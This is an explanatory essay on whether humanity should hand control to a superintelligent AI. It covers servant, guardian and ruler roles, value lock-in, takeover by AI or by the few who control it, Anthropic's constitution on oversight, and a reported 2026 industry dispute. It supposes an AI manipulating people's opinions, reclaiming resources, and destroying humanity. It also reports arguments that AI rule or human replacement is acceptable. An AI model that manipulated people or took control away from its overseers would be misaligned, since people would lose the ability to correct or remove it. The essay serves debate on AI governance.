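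An AI could make people rich far more easily than it could share power with them. A billionth of the Sun's output is about 19,000 times the energy humanity uses now, although people would have to use most of it away from the Earth to avoid overheating the planet. With that much energy, everyone could be far wealthier than anyone is today. But a billionth of the control over the solar system would give people almost no influence over what happens to it, and they would have no way to stop the AI if it later decided to take the energy back.

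## What would a well-meaning system do, and should it rule?

An AI that controlled the Earth and cared a great deal about people would still have to decide how far to interfere in their lives. Tobacco, for example, kills more than seven million people a year, and most of them chose to smoke. Writers on benevolent superintelligence have proposed several roles for it, and each would lead it to treat smokers differently.

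| Role | What it would do about smoking | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A servant that acts only on instruction | Help a health ministry reduce smoking, or a cigarette company increase it | Whoever gives the instructions |
| A guardian that prevents catastrophes and otherwise leaves people alone | Probably nothing | Nobody, unless its power expires or people keep a veto |
| A ruler that pursues human welfare | Reduce smoking by whatever means worked best | Nobody, unless it chose to listen |
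| An agent of what people would want on reflection | Help smokers quit, if they would want that after careful thought | Only people as it predicts they would become |

A superintelligent servant would leave people in charge and able to change their minds, which makes it sound like the safest option, but it could do great harm by following a careless order. People could also check very little of its work. If it managed a country's hospitals, one instruction to cut waiting times might lead to millions of separate decisions. Its masters might also disagree. If the health ministry and the cigarette company each had a superintelligent servant, they would carry on the same fight with more capable help. Obeying orders wouldn't settle the conflict, so somebody would have to decide whose orders came first.

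A guardian would work much like the unobtrusive singleton that Bostrom imagined. It might stop nuclear wars, engineered plagues and attempts to build a hostile superintelligence, but let people run everything else. To stop these threats, it would need to watch every laboratory and data centre on Earth, so it would have a ruler's powers even if it seldom used them.

It would also need a definition of catastrophe. If that meant anything that kills a million people a year, smoking would qualify and most wars would not. Smoking would still qualify if the definition excluded risks that people choose for themselves, because secondhand smoke kills more than a million people a year. Leaving people alone would also harm some of them. A guardian that prevented all wars would protect dictators from invasion, and if it counted civil wars it might protect them from their own people. People could limit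 its term and vote on whether to renew it, but no one could make it leave if it refused.

An AI ruler could end the dictatorships as well as the wars. According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, the blogger Scott Alexander seems to favour something like this. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he asks, why not tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit"? A ruler's mistakes would come from its idea of welfare. If it cared mostly about long life, it might ban mountaineering along with cigarettes. If it cared about people's approval, it might find it easier to change their opinions than to govern well.

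### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a way around this that he called "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An obedient servant would hand him box A, but a friend would give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to apply the same reasoning to values, so that it wouldn't be stuck with the moral views of its programmers or their century. He also hoped this would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI, since everybody's wishes would count.

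The method leaves many choices to whoever designs the reflection. A person might come out of a thousand simulated years of thinking in a monastery with different wishes than after a thousand years at sea, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. The designers must also decide whether to count babies, animals or conscious machines. And people might never agree, even after reflection. Yudkowsky suggested that it should take less agreement to block an action than to approve one. If 60% of people would on reflection want to abolish meat and 40% would not, the AI might do nothing, and with enough disagreements like this it would act much like a guardian.

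Correcting the system would be difficult. Living people might hate what it did, and it could answer that they would approve if they understood. That might be true, as it was for Fred, but a manipulative AI would give the same answer. Fred can check by opening the box, but nobody can check the result of a thousand years of reflection without doing the reflecting.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

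Every government makes mistakes, and people's main protection over time is being able to replace it. Suppose one new government in ten turns out badly. If voters remove the bad ones after one term and keep the good ones for three, they will spend about 4% of their time under bad governments. With an AI ruler they can't remove, they would face a 10% chance of bad government forever. If its designers reduced that risk to 4%, the average time under bad government would be about the same, but people would have no way to recover if the AI turned out badly, as voters can after a bad term.

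A ruler wouldn't have to be wicked for this to matter. One that had taken its values from educated European opinion in 1700 would probably have protected slavery, and done so efficiently ever since. Researchers call this *value lock-in*. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a civilisation locked permanently into the values of today's humans "outright dystopian", as they write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*

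An AI ruler whose values never changed would keep its original errors. Its designers could instead let it revise its values as it learned, but then its values might get worse, and people with no power over it would be unable to stop it.

Lock-in also binds people who had no say in it. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports Teslo's argument that a permanent transfer of authority could stop later generations from choosing for themselves. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, so even a unanimous vote today would leave out nearly everyone the AI would rule.

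### Which questions can wait?

People could hand over some questions to AI and keep others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the common view that people need only align AI and it will solve the remaining problems. They give three kinds of reason to settle some matters early.

Some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does. For example, a weaker AI may be able to help somebody design new weapons.

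Some solutions will stop being available. Slow institutions take years to reform, and early decisions, such as those about the rights of digital beings, may set precedents that are hard to change. Agreements to share power are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose ten countries each have a one in ten chance of controlling the first superintelligence. An agreement to share would guarantee each a tenth of the benefits instead of a small chance at all of them, and most governments would probably take it. Once one country had won, the same agreement would require it to give up nine-tenths of the benefits. This opportunity may already be shrinking, because the leading companies are concentrated in a few countries that know they are ahead.

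Early action can also change when superintelligent help arrives, how good it is, and who gets to use it. For example, a government could remove rules that make it needlessly hard for its officials to use advanced AI.

Questions with none of these features can wait, because better advisers will be available later. For example, nobody needs to decide now how cities should use their land once machines do all the farming.

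MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about speed. If the last century's events had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help, but people would still have to read the advice and argue about it. This is a good reason to prepare early, and one of the better reasons for eventually letting AI make some decisions by itself.

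### What if it obeys only a few people?

An AI could do exactly what its owners wanted and still end most people's influence over the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by a superintelligence and takeover by the humans who control it as separate dangers.

With automated forces, these people wouldn't need soldiers, who might refuse orders. Their rule might even continue after their deaths, because they could instruct the superintelligence to go on enforcing their wishes. That would lock in their values as firmly as an AI would lock in its own. It isn't obvious whether this would be better or worse than rule by a misaligned AI. Human rulers would probably want other people around and might change their minds, but they might also enjoy humiliating their enemies, which an indifferent machine would not.

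To make this less likely, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. Another defence is to build an AI that refuses some orders. Anthropic attempts this in its constitution for Claude, a document that describes the character the company tries to give its models in training.

In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, and to put this above its broader ethical judgement during the current period. Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it should not resist correction or shutdown by lying, sabotaging its work or trying to escape. Anthropic's reason is that training is unreliable, so a model might have bad values without knowing it. If models defer to people, people lose whatever a model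 with good values would have done better, but they keep the chance to fix one with bad values.

The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Past seizures of power needed many people to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as being in the same position as those people, able to refuse. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is gaining it, whether they are doing so in secret, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it. Anthropic adds that people should be extremely cautious about giving AI high-stakes power that nobody could take back, and should avoid doing so for now if they can.

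These rules combine a servant's deference with a little of a guardian's independence, and the two conflict if the overseers are the ones seizing power. Claude may then refuse to help but may not fight back, so the rules protect against a takeover only if the plotters need Claude's help, and they might use another model. Anthropic also wrote the document and could rewrite it, so it is a weaker safeguard against Anthropic than against anyone else. Finally, a written rule works only if training instils it, and the incidents of 2026 show that nobody can assume it will.

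### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

She also collected public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he told *The New York Times* that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using standards derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

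Rival executives had already objected, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a conference that month called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. Castro (2026), in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that, as in old arguments about autocracy, faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer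 drug. He said that even some tasks might need to slow down or stop, including AI development without enough human supervision. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without changing what they were building.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Williams argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

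Castro seems right to suggest that the executives may be closer in practice than they sound. Amodei, Wang and Altman all say people should stay in control, and their companies are all automating as much work as they can. Amodei's distinction between a task and government is useful but needs a clearer boundary. A driverless car is completing a task because its passenger chooses the destination and a regulator can order it off the road. By the same test, an AI that allocates liver transplants is completing a task if doctors set the criteria and can change them, and governing if it sets the criteria itself. Amodei presented the economy in his essay as a possibility, not a plan, but the AI in it would be governing unless people could overrule its view of what to reward.

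Nobody knows how many people in the industry want a handover. Williams cites an essay by Teslo estimating that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote it. Many who expect AI to rule may not want it to. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people agree because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball writes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that he was speaking for himself.

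### The case for letting AI rule

The strongest practical argument for AI rule is that it could save lives. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If AI drivers could prevent four-fifths of those deaths, nearly a million people would die needlessly each year that humans insisted on driving. Wars, epidemics and bad economic policy also kill people, and an AI ruler wiser than any cabinet, with no career to protect, might prevent most of those deaths too. Mills reports that supporters see refusing to hand over control in such circumstances as irrational, or even unethical.

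Most people would also give up very little political influence. One vote in a national election almost never changes the result, and people under dictators don't have even that. An AI that listened to every citizen for an hour a week might give them more influence than they have ever had.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handing over control, but thinks the other plans he has seen either involve something worse or would soon fall apart. For example, if every country keeps its own obedient superintelligence, a country that lets its AI act without waiting for human approval gains an advantage, and the others have to follow. Not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as doomed.

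The moral argument starts with humans taking over the gorillas' world without asking them. If greater intelligence justified that, it would also justify AI taking over from humans. If it didn't, human dominance was never legitimate, and people can't complain of injustice when they lose it. AI systems might also have experiences and interests of their own, and they could eventually far outnumber humans.

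Some people go further and would accept a world with no humans in it. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed everyone, and called it arrogant to think the human form should last forever. They also recount how Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Teslo discusses an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

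### The case against

The gorilla argument gives people no reason to hand the whole world over to a superintelligence. If intelligence gives no right to rule, a superintelligence has no such right either. People's claim to govern themselves has never depended on their being the most intelligent creatures, and democracies don't give smarter citizens extra votes. The argument does give people a reason to treat gorillas better, and to give conscious machines, if any exist, some say in a shared world.

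Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Sutton and Page that non-human minds matter, and they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they think one built in a hurry might not be conscious, and probably wouldn't want a universe full of flourishing minds even if it were. In a parable by Soares, an AI destroys humanity and young alien civilisations, then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a paradox of tolerance in which people who want many kinds of mind to flourish can't give absolute power to a mind that wants only one kind. This is a strong reply to anyone who would welcome whatever AI comes next, but a weaker one to someone who would welcome only a conscious and kind successor, if people could somehow know that they had built one.

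Alexander's proposal depends on knowing exactly that, and Teslo doubts that people could ever be sure. She argues that once people had given up oversight, they also couldn't tell whether the AI was still using its power in their interests. Supporters might answer that people will eventually be able to read an AI's values directly. If so, people would lose little by waiting until then, unless a rival acts first.

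People could also get most of the benefits without a handover. A minister who accepts an AI's advice nine times out of ten gets much of its value. Some of the rejected advice may be good, but the minister can still say no when the AI is wrong. This works badly in emergencies, when there is no time to ask a person. But people already authorise machines in advance for narrow purposes, such as shutting down a reactor, and can withdraw the authority afterwards. The difficult case is Mowshowitz's, where rivals punish anyone who keeps a human in the loop. A treaty might prevent that, though it would have to hold for as long as the technology existed.

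Teslo's main objection would apply even if the AI were perfectly kind. She describes people in such a future as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when anyone would ask most of humanity for its consent. She has also found almost no satisfying answers to how people would still be useful to one another.

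Some people would accept such a life in exchange for an end to war and disease, and it would be presumptuous to call them wrong. But Williams says handing over control is extremely unpopular with the public. An AI that cared about what people want would have to take that into account. It might conclude, as a ruler would, that the public was mistaken, or it might decline to rule until people changed their minds on their own.
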